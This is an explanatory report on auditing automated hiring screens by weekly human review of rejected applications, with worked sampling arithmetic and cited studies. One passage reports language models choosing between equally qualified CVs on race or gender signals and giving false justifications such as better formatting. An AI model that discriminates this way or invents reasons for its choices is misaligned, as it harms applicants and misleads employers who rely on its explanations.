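# Weekly human review of rejected applicants and the authority to stop automated screening

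## How automated screening rejects applicants and why the errors stay hidden

Many employers use software to score, rank or filter job applications before a person reads them, and applications that fall short usually go no further. Some of the rejected applicants could have done the job, but the employer ordinarily never learns which ones. Weekly human review of rejected applicants is a safeguard in which people read a sample of the rejected applications and count how many should have gone forward. It works together with a second safeguard, stop authority, which is a named person's recognised power to halt automated rejections without first getting someone else's approval.

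Estimates of how many employers screen this way depend heavily on what counts as a tool. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in which 94% used some automated means to filter or rank candidates, which could be as simple as a keyword filter. Employers use these tools to handle large numbers of applications. The hiring platform Greenhouse counted about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly triple the 2017 figure, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*. A recruiting manager at the cybersecurity company Huntress told IT Brew that she receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications for each role.

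### From application to rejection

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one screening process in unusual detail. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that supplied screening tools to employers, and cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants applied for a particular vacancy, then played 12 or 16 online games on the pymetrics platform, designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The software converted their play into a set of features, which a model built for that position used to produce a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were marked "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", though some employers saw the result as red, yellow or green in their own software.

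On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cut-off. The employer still made the final choice, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than anyone could read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" score as a rejection.

Most tools score more familiar material than games. According to *Key findings*, a chapter of a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), employers used tools to score CVs, written applications, answers to interview questions and speech in video interviews. Often the recruiter sets weights for qualities that suit the role, such as adaptability, and the software combines them into a "fit score". The later steps are much the same whatever the input, and applicants who score below a cut-off get a rejection notice. The rejection may involve no human at all, or a manager may have clicked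 to confirm what the score implied. Applications rejected either way belong to the rejected pool, meaning all the applications that the tool turned down in a given period.

Many employers also start with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds a required qualification. Recruiters call these "kill questions" or knockout questions. The software applies a fixed rule to the answers and does not evaluate the applicant. Such a rule can still reject the wrong people, because an applicant misreads the question or the job never needed the qualification, but anyone who reads the rule can see what it does.

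A score from a model is harder to check. In January and February 2026, the campaigning organisation Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). Its investigators set up ten identical job listings and applied to each with an identical CV, once for a technologist's post and once for a legal officer's. Both platforms gave different scores to the same CV, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description also scored higher than the human-written ones, although they didn't name the candidate's employers or universities. The test covered too few platforms and job types to estimate an error rate for the industry, but it shows that an applicant near the cut-off may be rejected only because of chance variation in the score.

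The pymetrics models, by contrast, were deterministic, so the same gameplay and the same model always produced the same score, even when that score was wrong. The company reused an applicant's results for any application within the next 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. An applicant underrated by one of these models would therefore get the same score at another employer that used it, so applying elsewhere may not correct the error. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the employers had decided independently.

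### Selective labels

When a screening tool passes an unsuitable applicant, the employer finds out because the person interviews badly or does the job badly. The employer gets no such feedback about a suitable applicant the tool rejected. Whether or not that applicant takes another job, their record looks exactly like that of someone the tool was right to reject.

Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for situations where outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released the defendant, so the people with observed outcomes are not a random sample of everyone who came before the judge. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new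 system come from the decision process that one hopes to improve.

For hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment systems, writes the point as a product of probabilities. With an interview as the intermediate step and a hire as the outcome, it comes to this:

P(recorded hire) = P(seen) × P(interviewed, if seen) × P(hired, if interviewed)

If nobody reads an application, or nobody interviews the applicant, the applicant's suitability is missing data, not a negative result. An employer that records every rejected applicant as "not hired", and then reads "not hired" as "not suitable" when evaluating the tool, counts the tool's own rejections as evidence that the tool was right.

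Training can repeat the mistake of treating people as unsuitable without evidence. For each model, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success and contrasted them with random profiles from its database, though nobody had found the people in those profiles unsuitable for the job.

Li and colleagues faced this problem when they studied a Fortune 500 company's records of 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019. Human recruiters did the first screening and rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs, so the company learned how only one applicant in twenty would do at interview. One way the researchers estimated how rejected applicants would have done was to compare strict and lenient recruiters, who received applications at random. If the strict recruiters had been rejecting mainly weak applicants, the people they passed should have done better at interview than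 those whom lenient recruiters passed, but they did no better. This suggests that the additional people whom strict recruiters rejected would, on average, have been about as likely to be hired as those they passed.

That result is about people, not software, and it measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions. It complicates the arguments both for and against automation, because errors stay just as hidden in human screening and a human reader is not automatically a reliable check on a machine.

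When a model learns only from the applicants it favours, it gets no results that could show which of its low scores are wrong. In the same study, Li and colleagues simulated a conventional model, which picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired and then updates on the results. It would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were uncertain, would have raised the share to 24.3%. They estimated that 27% of the people the second model chose would have been hired, compared with 32% for the conventional model and 10% for the human recruiters.

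Recruiters seem to suspect that their systems reject qualified candidates. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey reported by IT Brew, only 21% were "very confident" that this was not happening. The survey was run by a vendor and measured confidence, so it gives no error rate. The consultancy West Monroe ran a more useful check. For six months it used an AI tool for finding candidates alongside its own manual selection, found that the tool left out people its reviewers preferred, and had the vendor adjust it. The account doesn't say how many such people there were, but the method is right because somebody looked at what the tool had left out.

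Even an employer's own figures can hide a fault if it pools them across positions. Across all the pymetrics applications, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group, so the pooled ratio looks unremarkable. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. A low selection rate does not prove that any particular rejection was wrong, but these results suggest that a bad model for one position can go unnoticed in the pooled figures.

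### What happens to the low scorers

Human review could catch these errors as they occur, and most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that theirs did. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It came out on 31 March 2026, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Most of the employers described their tools as support for decisions that people made, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

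A case study in the ICO report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who could see each candidate's full responses and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but in practice prioritised the green candidates, read some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated decisions, which trigger additional legal safeguards. When reviewers divide their attention this way, the errors they would be best placed to notice are in the applications they barely read.

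Some employers skip even a token human review of rejections. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK-based HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

A second case study, in the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, concerns an employer that assessed candidates through an online chat. A red score did not formally rule out an interview. But the ICO saw no evidence that the employer periodically checked all the tool's decisions for accuracy, fairness or bias, and the employer did not track how often a human reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. That count should have been easy to keep, but it would have needed careful interpretation. If managers barely look at red candidates, few will get offers however good they are, and a count near zero would reflect the managers' habits as much as the tool's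 accuracy.

A few employers carried out regular bias reviews, some of them monthly. These reviews usefully compare outcomes between groups, but a tool that rejects suitable people from every group at the same rate can still pass.

The ICO acknowledges that employers took part voluntarily and that its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. The report names no employer or tool. It covers organisational processes but not what happened to applicants, and the ICO did not fully explore how accurate the tools were. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others, although nobody has checked. The findings are decent evidence that low-scoring applications often go unread, but they don't show how many of those applicants were suitable.

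### Two borrowed safeguards and a running example

Finding that number requires someone to read rejected applications, and reading all of them would defeat the purpose of the tool. The American military faced a similar choice when testing bullets during the Second World War, an early use of acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none risked failures in battle. Dodge proposed drawing a random sample from each lot and using the result to decide what to do with the whole lot.

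Reviewing rejected applications differs from acceptance sampling in a factory. Reading an application does not use it up, so cost and time are the only reasons to sample, and the employer can still reinstate anyone the reviewers find was wrongly rejected. The reviewers sample rejected applications, whereas factory inspectors sample goods they are about to ship. Acceptance sampling is meant for deciding whether to accept a lot, not necessarily for estimating its quality, but an employer will usually want the estimate as well. The authority to stop screening also has a precedent in factories. Toyota says its production system has a cord that workers can pull to halt the line when they notice an abnormality.

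Suppose an employer's screening tool handles 2,000 applications a week, forwards 400 and rejects 1,600. Interviewers find 240 of the 400 suitable. If 5% of the rejected applicants were also suitable, the tool would have rejected 80 suitable people that week.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent forward | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Rejected | 80 | 1,520 | 1,600 |
| Total | 320 | 1,680 | 2,000 |

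"Suitable" here means only that the application should have gone forward under a standard the employer set in advance. The 80 applicants were wrongly rejected and lost a chance to be considered, though most of them would probably not have got the job.

The loss can be measured in two ways. The wrong-rejection rate is the share of rejected applicants who should have gone forward, 80 / 1,600 = 5%. Statisticians call it the false omission rate, and lawyers who use software to search documents for a court case call it elusion. The miss rate is the share of suitable applicants who were rejected, 80 / 320 = 25%. Recall, a common term in machine learning, is one minus the miss rate, or 75% here. A vendor could truthfully report that 95% of its tool's rejections are correct even though the tool rejects a quarter of suitable applicants.

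Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool classifies 240 + 1,520 = 1,760 applications correctly, or 88%, but a tool that rejected every applicant would be correct 84% of the time.

The two rates diverge because the rejected pool is so much larger than the group of suitable people who got through. If w is the wrong-rejection rate, R the number of rejections and S the number of suitable applicants sent forward, then

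miss rate = wR / (wR + S)

If a tool rejects 1,600 applications and sends forward 240 suitable people, a wrong-rejection rate of 1% means 16 people wrongly rejected and a miss rate of about 6%. At 2% the miss rate is about 12%, and at 10% it is 40%. An employer that sent forward the same 240 suitable people but rejected only 400 applications would lose 20 people at a wrong-rejection rate of 5%, for a miss rate of about 8%. Interpreting a wrong-rejection rate therefore requires knowing how many applications the tool rejects.

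The employer knows the total for each row of the table, and it learns the split between 240 and 160 from its interviews. It does not know the figure of 80, which the weekly sample is meant to estimate. The estimate needs to be fairly precise, because a wrong-rejection rate of 5% means the tool is losing a quarter of the suitable applicants, while a rate of 10% means it is losing two-fifths.

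## Deciding what counts as a wrong rejection

The running example assumed that 5% of rejected applicants were suitable, but that figure depends on what "suitable" means. In the same sample of 100 rejected applicants, a reviewer who counts only the applications that the software garbled might find one wrong rejection, while a reviewer who counts everyone who met the advertised requirements might find thirty, and neither would be mistaken. The employer therefore has to write down the standard before anyone opens the sample, because reviewers who choose it afterwards can make the tool look as good or as bad as they like. The employer also needs a separate standard for each requisition, the recruiters' term for one advertised vacancy with its own criteria and applicants.

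### Five standards, starting with the easiest to check

The simplest check is whether the tool read the application correctly, which a reviewer can determine without judging the applicant. The reviewer compares the CV with the tool's record of it and looks for errors, such as a degree lost when the software converted the file or ten years in a job recorded as one year.

A tool can record every fact in an application and still score it differently depending on the wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested this by rewording CVs without changing the competence they described. Two long-established keyword-matching methods had flip rates of only 4.0% and 5.2%. The language models that scored CVs directly were much less stable, even though the best of them beat keyword matching on the paper's measure of validity. Stability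 alone doesn't make a method good, since a method that ignores most of a CV will also give stable results. But a reviewer who suspects that wording caused a rejection can rephrase the application, run it through the tool again and see whether the decision changes.

Under a stricter standard, a rejection is wrong if the applicant met the stated requirements, such as a nursing registration or three years of bookkeeping. The reviewer can check this using only the advertisement and the application, unless a requirement is vague, such as "strong communicator".

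A written scoring guide lists the criteria for the job, describes what earns each number of points, and sets the total at which an application should go forward. Reviewers still have to use some judgement, so they will sometimes differ. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) trained four professional recruiters on the definitions in one guide, then had them all use it to score the same 100 recorded interviews. The correlation between their scores was 0.66, which the researchers call a high level of agreement. Reviewers with that level of agreement could still often disagree about individual applicants near the pass mark.

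The two hardest standards to apply are whether the applicant would have passed an interview and whether they would have done the job well, because a reviewer can't determine either from the file. A reviewer who says "I would have interviewed her" is making a prediction that nobody can check without interviewing her.

In a weekly review, reviewers can settle whether the tool read the application correctly and whether the applicant met the stated requirements. They can also apply a scoring guide reasonably well. Recording the answers separately is useful because repeated misreadings need a different fix from repeated low scores for people who met every requirement. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. If they read 100 applications, find 4 wrong rejections and can't settle another 3, the rate of wrong rejections in that sample is between 4% and 7%.

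This works best when the tool and the reviewer look at the same material. The pymetrics models scored gameplay, and a reviewer can't check from a CV whether they measured an applicant's taste for risk correctly. The reviewer can still check whether the applicant met the requirements. But if the CV looks strong and the game score is low, the two may measure different things, and only interviews or job performance could show which is the better guide.

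### When suitable applicants outnumber the places

Judging each rejection in isolation doesn't work when interview places are scarce. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the employer can interview 400 of them. If 3,000 applicants meet the stated requirements, the employer must reject at least 2,600 of those, however good its screening tool is. If each of them counts as a wrong rejection, even a perfect tool has a wrong-rejection rate of 2,600 / 9,600, or 27%. A tool that picked 400 people at random would advance about 120 who met the requirements and reject the other 2,880, for a rate of 30%. The two rates are so close that the measure is nearly useless for finding faults in a tool.

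Raising the cut-off also increases the rate of wrong rejections, even when the tool has not changed. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) models an employer that puts applicants through several imperfect tests. Suppose half the applicants are skilled, and each of three tests gives the wrong result one time in three. If the employer accepts anyone who passes at least two tests, 26% of the people it rejects are skilled. If it requires applicants to pass all three, that share rises to 42%, while the share of unskilled people among those it accepts falls from 26% to 11%. An employer that raises its cut-off because it is receiving many more applications should expect a similar rise in wrong rejections.

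When places are limited, a better test is whether a rejected applicant was stronger than the weakest applicant who went forward. For example, a scoring guide for an accounts assistant role might give up to three points on each of four criteria.

| | Bookkeeping | Spreadsheets | Month-end accounts | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest applicant advanced | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Rejected applicant A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
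| Rejected applicant B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Applicant A matches or beats the advanced applicant on every criterion, so A scores higher overall whatever weight the employer gives to each. If the scores are right, rejecting A was wrong. Applicant B has a higher total than the advanced applicant but is weaker on month-end accounts and writing. If month-end accounts counted double, the two would tie at 7. Whether B was wrongly rejected depends on the weights, so the employer has to set those in advance too. A tie is not a wrong rejection, because the employer had to reject one of the two applicants.

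Comparing rejected applicants with the weakest advanced applicant is misleading if that person advanced by mistake. If one advanced applicant had a total of 2, almost everyone in the rejected pool would look wrongly rejected, even though only one interview place went to the wrong person. It is better to count a rejection as wrong when the applicant is among the 400 who would score highest on the guide. Because only 400 people advance, each one from outside that group displaces one person in it. If 10% of those advanced are from outside the group, 40 people in the group are among the 9,600 rejected.

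Suppose a screen advances 400 of 10,000 applicants and rejects 40 of the 400 strongest. Its miss rate is 10%, but only about 0.4% of its rejections are wrong, or one in 240. A reviewer could read rejected applications for weeks without finding a wrong rejection. Because the number of places is fixed, each wrong rejection gives a place to a weaker applicant, so one in ten of the advanced applications would come from someone outside the strongest 400. Scoring some of the advanced applications as well therefore makes the errors easier to detect. This is difficult because the employer doesn't know what total score the 400th strongest applicant would get and has to estimate it from samples of both groups.

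### How often tools fail a clear comparison

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on comparisons like the one between A and the advanced applicant. They wanted CVs with a known right answer that didn't depend on recruiters' decisions, which may also be wrong. So they took 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a CV for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding the same number of preferred ones. The better candidate in each pair had all the other's qualifications and at least one more. Nine models had to pick the better candidate or abstain.

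When the candidates differed by a single qualification, the models picked the better one in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which system had written the CVs. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 96% on average. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones generally did better, so current models may well score higher. But the models did worst on small differences, and applicants close to a cut-off tend to differ by little.

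For the typical model, 93% of errors were abstentions, in which it chose neither candidate, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Whether an abstention harms anyone depends on what the employer does next. It adds some work if a person then reads both applications, but it becomes a rejection if the employer's system treats "no clear preference" as a reason not to advance someone.

Most models also picked a candidate in more than 10% of pairs where the two were equally qualified and their CVs differed only in signals of race or gender, when they should have abstained. Some of their explanations were false, such as a claim that one CV was better formatted when the formatting was similar. An employer shouldn't take a reason like that as evidence that a rejection was sound.

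Castleman and colleagues describe good results on their test as necessary but not sufficient. Real applicants rarely differ so neatly, and in a further test on anonymised real CVs the models' success rate fell by 9 percentage points on average. The method is still practical because an employer can build such pairs from its own job descriptions and run them through its own tool. This would show whether the tool can make easy distinctions, but not how many real applicants it had wrongly rejected. Finding that out still requires reading their applications.

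### Interviewing some of the low scorers

The employer has to interview some rejected applicants to learn whether they would have passed. Each week, it can choose a small random share of the low scorers and send them forward with the applicants who passed the screening. The interviewers shouldn't know which candidates were chosen this way, since an interviewer who knows about a low score may look for the reason for it. They can know that the employer does this, as long as nothing in the file or the schedule identifies those candidates.

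In the running example, the tool rejects 1,600 applicants a week. Advancing 1% of them at random adds 16 interviews to the existing 400, an increase of 4%. If 5% of the rejected pool would pass, the employer will find less than one suitable person a week this way, or about 40 a year. Finding each one takes 20 interviews, compared with fewer than two among the applicants the tool advanced. Random advancement is therefore a slow and fairly expensive check that supplements the weekly reading rather than replacing it.

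An employer might hope to avoid the expense by estimating the answer from old records. Li and colleagues had to do this because they had archival data and could not assign applicants at random. One of their methods gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the recruiters usually turned down. If recruiters had interviewed one in twenty applicants with a certain background, each of those interviewed would count as twenty. They used this method to estimate how many of each algorithm's choices would have been hired.

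The method assumes that recruiters did not choose applicants on the basis of something missing from the records. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interview when recruiters had interviewed only five of them. If those five were better than the other 45 in ways the data didn't capture, the model would overrate theatre graduates. Li and colleagues compared strict and lenient recruiters and found no sign of this. The method also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. That was true of the recruiters in their study, but it is not true of a tool with a fixed cut-off, where nobody below the line is interviewed and there are no similar applicants to judge them by. A random draw solves this problem by giving every low scorer a small, known chance of an interview.

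Li and colleagues' second model is another way to choose low scorers. It gives extra credit for uncertainty, which favours people whose backgrounds are unusual in the training data. This may improve the model faster than random selection does, but the people it picks are not typical of the rejected pool, so their success rate can't be used as the wrong-rejection rate.

If the employer tries to save money by interviewing only people just below the cut-off, it will miss suitable applicants with much lower scores. Suppose 200 of the 1,600 rejected applicants fall just below the cut-off and 30 of them are suitable, while another 50 suitable people are scattered among the 1,400 with lower scores. Interviewing the 200 would show that 15% of them were suitable. The employer could use that figure to estimate what it would gain by lowering the cut-off a little, but it would not learn about the 50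 people further down. It would also miss faults such as an unreadable file, which may push a strong applicant's score close to zero.

Random advancement is fair to applicants only if the interview is real. People chosen in the draw should be able to get the job on the same terms as anyone else, because an interview held just to collect data would waste their time under false pretences. Their interviews should also be added to the usual number. If the employer keeps the total at 400, 16 people with higher scores lose their interviews to the experiment. Low scorers who aren't drawn are no worse off than before, and each had the same chance of being drawn. The share should be small, because most of the people invited will probably fail after preparing for an interview the employer didn't expect them to pass. But that is a weak reason to have no draw at all, since without one these applicants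 are certain to be rejected by a tool that nobody has checked. The draw should exclude people who lack a legally required licence, because no interview could make them eligible, though reviewers still need to check that the tool was right about the licence.

Some recent field experiments come close to this design. Avery and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. A commercial tool scored the CVs from 0 to 100, but the researchers rejected nobody on that score, so applicants below an employer's usual cut-off could still be interviewed. Recruiters and an AI tool each scored 1,019 recorded interviews, and the researchers looked up the applicants' careers about a year later. The AI interview scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores or the CV measures at predicting who found work, changed jobs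 or held a senior post. If CV measures predict careers that poorly, a tool could apply its CV criteria perfectly and still reject many people who would have done well.

In the experiment, only 40% of the people invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% for a live online one. At that rate, an employer that used recorded interviews for its random draw of low scorers would have no interview results for more than half of the people it picked, and those who dropped out may differ from those who stayed. The experiment's career measures are also indirect, because someone who found a new job within a year did not necessarily do it well.

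In a larger trial, according to Chicago Booth, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive offers and to stay in the job. This is evidence about how to interview people, but it doesn't show how many suitable people an automated screen had turned away.

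Job performance is even harder to learn about. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in Li and colleagues' training data had performance ratings, too few to build a reliable model. Some of the 40 or so suitable people whom a random draw might find in a year would lose out to other candidates or decline an offer, leaving even fewer whose performance could be measured. Large employers with high turnover could get an answer sooner, at least on how long people stay, but most others will have to settle for interview results.

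### Whether recruiters can judge the tool

There is good evidence against the assumption, made so far in this argument, that a reviewer who disagrees with a tool is more likely to be right. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs roughly similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could follow the rating or ignore it. After the firms adopted the test, the people they hired stayed about 25% longer.

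The study then looked at how often each of 445 managers made exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Because some managers had more opportunities to do this, the researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies. An exception rate one standard deviation above the average was associated with hires staying 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

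Some green and yellow applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. The greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and the yellows roughly 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was imprecise. The researchers could also measure output per hour at some of the firms, and they found no sign that the exceptions were more productive workers who left early.

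A manager who hires a red applicant over a green one makes much the same judgement as a reviewer who says a low scorer should have gone forward, and the manager may have met the applicant. Li and colleagues found something similar for CV screening. When their conventional algorithm and the recruiters favoured different interviewees, the company hired 17% to 20% of the algorithm's choices and 5% to 8% of the recruiters'. A reviewer's good general impression of a rejected applicant is therefore weak evidence that the rejection was wrong.

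Hoffman and colleagues' result has limits. Nobody assigned exceptions at random, and the data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like someone overriding the test. But the results barely changed when the researchers kept only the cases with enough green applicants to fill every post. The work was simple and people did it alone, and the researchers accept that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs or where managers supervise the people they hire. There was also evidence that the test predicted how long people stayed, and many screening tools lack such evidence.

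Recruiters' poor record at predicting who will succeed counts most strongly against asking reviewers whom they would have picked, and much less against having them check an application against a written standard. Suppose the advertisement asks for a forklift licence and the applicant lists one on page two, but the tool recorded none. The reviewer can point to the line and anyone can confirm it, without predicting how well the applicant would do the job. Applicant A's case is nearly as clear, provided a second reader would give similar points.

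A written standard can still be wrong about the job. The employer may have asked for a degree that makes no difference to the work, or a tool trained on how long employees stay may have learned a pattern that the scoring guide leaves out. Reviewers will then report some rejections as wrong even though they did the employer no harm. If reviewers keep disagreeing with the tool's rejections in the same way, the employer can give more of its random interviews to the applicants concerned and see how they do.

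## Choosing which rejected applications to review

Reviewers judge applications against a written standard, but they have time to read only a few. In the running example, the tool rejects 1,600 applications a week, and a small team might read 60. The choice of those 60 determines which faults the reviewers can find and whether they can draw any conclusions about the other 1,540.

Some faults affect scattered applications, such as when the software misreads certain files. Others affect everyone who applied for one job, such as a knockout question about a licence the job doesn't require. A tool may also rely on a proxy for a protected group, such as a postcode closely linked to race. Or the vendor may install a new version of the model that scores people differently.

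| Applications reviewed | Misread files | Wrong rule | Proxy for a protected group | New model version | Estimate for the whole pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | If common | If it affects many jobs | Weakly | Slowly | Yes |
| Random sample within strata | If common | Yes, with strata by requisition | Yes, with strata by group | Slowly | Yes, after weighting |
| Just below the cut-off | Rarely | Only if it costs a few points | Only if it costs a few points | Partly | No |
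| Picked for suspicion | Yes, if the signs are known | Yes, if the signs are known | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Paired test applications | If a pair tests the file format | If a pair tests the rule | If a pair tests the proxy | Quickly | No |

An employer can estimate the wrong-rejection rate for the whole pool only if every rejected application had a known, nonzero chance of being read. Of these designs, only random sampling meets that condition, but the others can find particular faults with far less reading.

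### Drawing from the whole pool

In a simple random sample, every rejected application has the same chance of selection. Reviewers don't have to guess where the screening makes mistakes, and the share of wrong rejections in the sample is a direct estimate of the share in the whole pool. If reviewers find 3 wrong rejections in a sample of 60, the estimate is 5%, or 80 people in a pool of 1,600.

The US Department of Labor already requires a similar review for unemployment insurance. Each week, states must draw random samples of both paid and denied claims and check whether the decisions were right. The checks on denials began in 2001, according to a department handbook. States sample denials even though wrongly denied claimants can complain or appeal. Rejected job applicants usually know much less about why they were turned down, so an employer has even less reason to rely on complaints.

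The employer should draw the sample from its list of everyone who applied, after removing those who went forward. The tool's log of scores may leave out mishandled applications, because a file that the software couldn't open may never have received a score. Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applications from the pymetrics data, which made sense for a study of the models' recommendations, but an employer looking for wrong rejections needs to include them.

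A simple random sample often misses a fault confined to one job. Suppose the 1,600 rejections come from 40 job requisitions with 40 rejections each, and a wrong rule at one of them has turned away 10 suitable people. A sample of 60 has about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 10. Even if it includes one, the reviewers will see one odd rejection with nothing to connect it to the other nine.

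### Dividing the pool and weighting the results

To take a stratified sample, the employer divides the rejected pool into parts, called strata, and randomly samples each. The strata might be based on score, job opening or applicant group, depending on the fault the employer is worried about. If it reads a larger share of some strata than others, it has to weight the results.

Suppose the employer divides its 1,600 rejections into three score bands and reads 20 applications from each.

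| Score band | Rejected | Read | Found wrong | Rejections per reading | Estimated wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 300 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Middle | 500 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Lowest | 800 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,600 | 60 | 4 | | 85 |

Each wrong rejection found in the top band represents 15 applications, because reviewers read one in 15. The weighted estimate is therefore 3 × 15 + 0 × 25 + 1 × 40 = 85 people, or 5.3% of the pool. The unweighted rate, 4 / 60 or 6.7%, would imply 107 people. It is too high because the top band, where reviewers found most of the errors, made up a third of the applications read but only 19% of the rejections.

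The lowest band accounts for 40 of the estimated 85 people, based on one wrongly rejected application. The estimate would have been 45 people (2.8%) if the sample had included no wrong rejections from that band, and 125 (7.8%) if it had included two. The tool may also have made mistakes in the middle band, even though the review found none there. If 5% of that band were wrong rejections, reading 20 applications would still turn up none about 36% of the time.

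*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then had a sample read to check the labels. In the largest stratum of postings labelled "not remote", each posting read could represent 300 postings, and this stratum accounted for most of the uncertainty in the results.

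Reading more of the lowest band would reduce the weight on each case there, but it would improve the overall estimate only slightly. Suppose the true wrong-rejection rates in the three bands are 12%, 4% and 3%, or 80 people in total. A simple random sample of 60 would estimate this total with a typical error (standard error) of about 45 people. Taking 20 from each band reduces the error to about 43, and the best possible split, roughly 18, 18 and 24, also gives about 43. So the main reason to stratify by score is to get a separate rate for each band. A simple random sample would include only about 11 applications from the top band, too few to learn much about the people who just missed the cut-off.

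Comparing error rates across strata can mislead when the strata contain very different shares of suitable people. Farahat divided the postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to label them remote, given their industry, experience level and type of work. In the group where remote jobs were rarest, the model missed 44 of 60 remote jobs (73%), but those 44 were only 1.2% of the postings it labelled "not remote". In the group where remote jobs were most common, it missed 743 of 1,403 (53%), which were 26% of the postings it labelled "not remote".

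In hiring terms, the first group would have a wrong-rejection rate of 1.2% and the second a rate of 26%, although the tool would have rejected a larger share of the suitable people in the first. An employer that ranked its requisitions by wrong-rejection rate would prioritize the wrong group. These counts treat the employers' own "remote" field as correct. Farahat later found that the field was often wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

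### The four-fifths rule and the case for sampling by requisition

Complete records can help an employer decide which requisitions to sample. If the employer has data on group membership and may lawfully use it, it can calculate each applicant group's selection rate, here the share of applicants the tool sends forward, without reading any applications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American regulators identify adverse impact by comparing each group's rate with the highest group's rate, using a threshold of four-fifths (0.8).

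This "four-fifths rule" may soon disappear from federal guidance. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on 16 October 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) asked the White House's regulatory office to review a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. Those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The anti-discrimination statute behind the guidelines would not change, and the ratio would still be a convenient way to find jobs that need a closer look.

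A ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, especially when few people apply. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also required the difference between the two selection rates to be statistically significant. If the rates are s₁ and s₂, the numbers of applicants are n₁ and n₂, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the absolute value of z was at least 1.96, the conventional 5% threshold. Their data covered 3,372,132 applicants and 1,746 positions, but they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Because hundreds of tests produce some false positives, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings.

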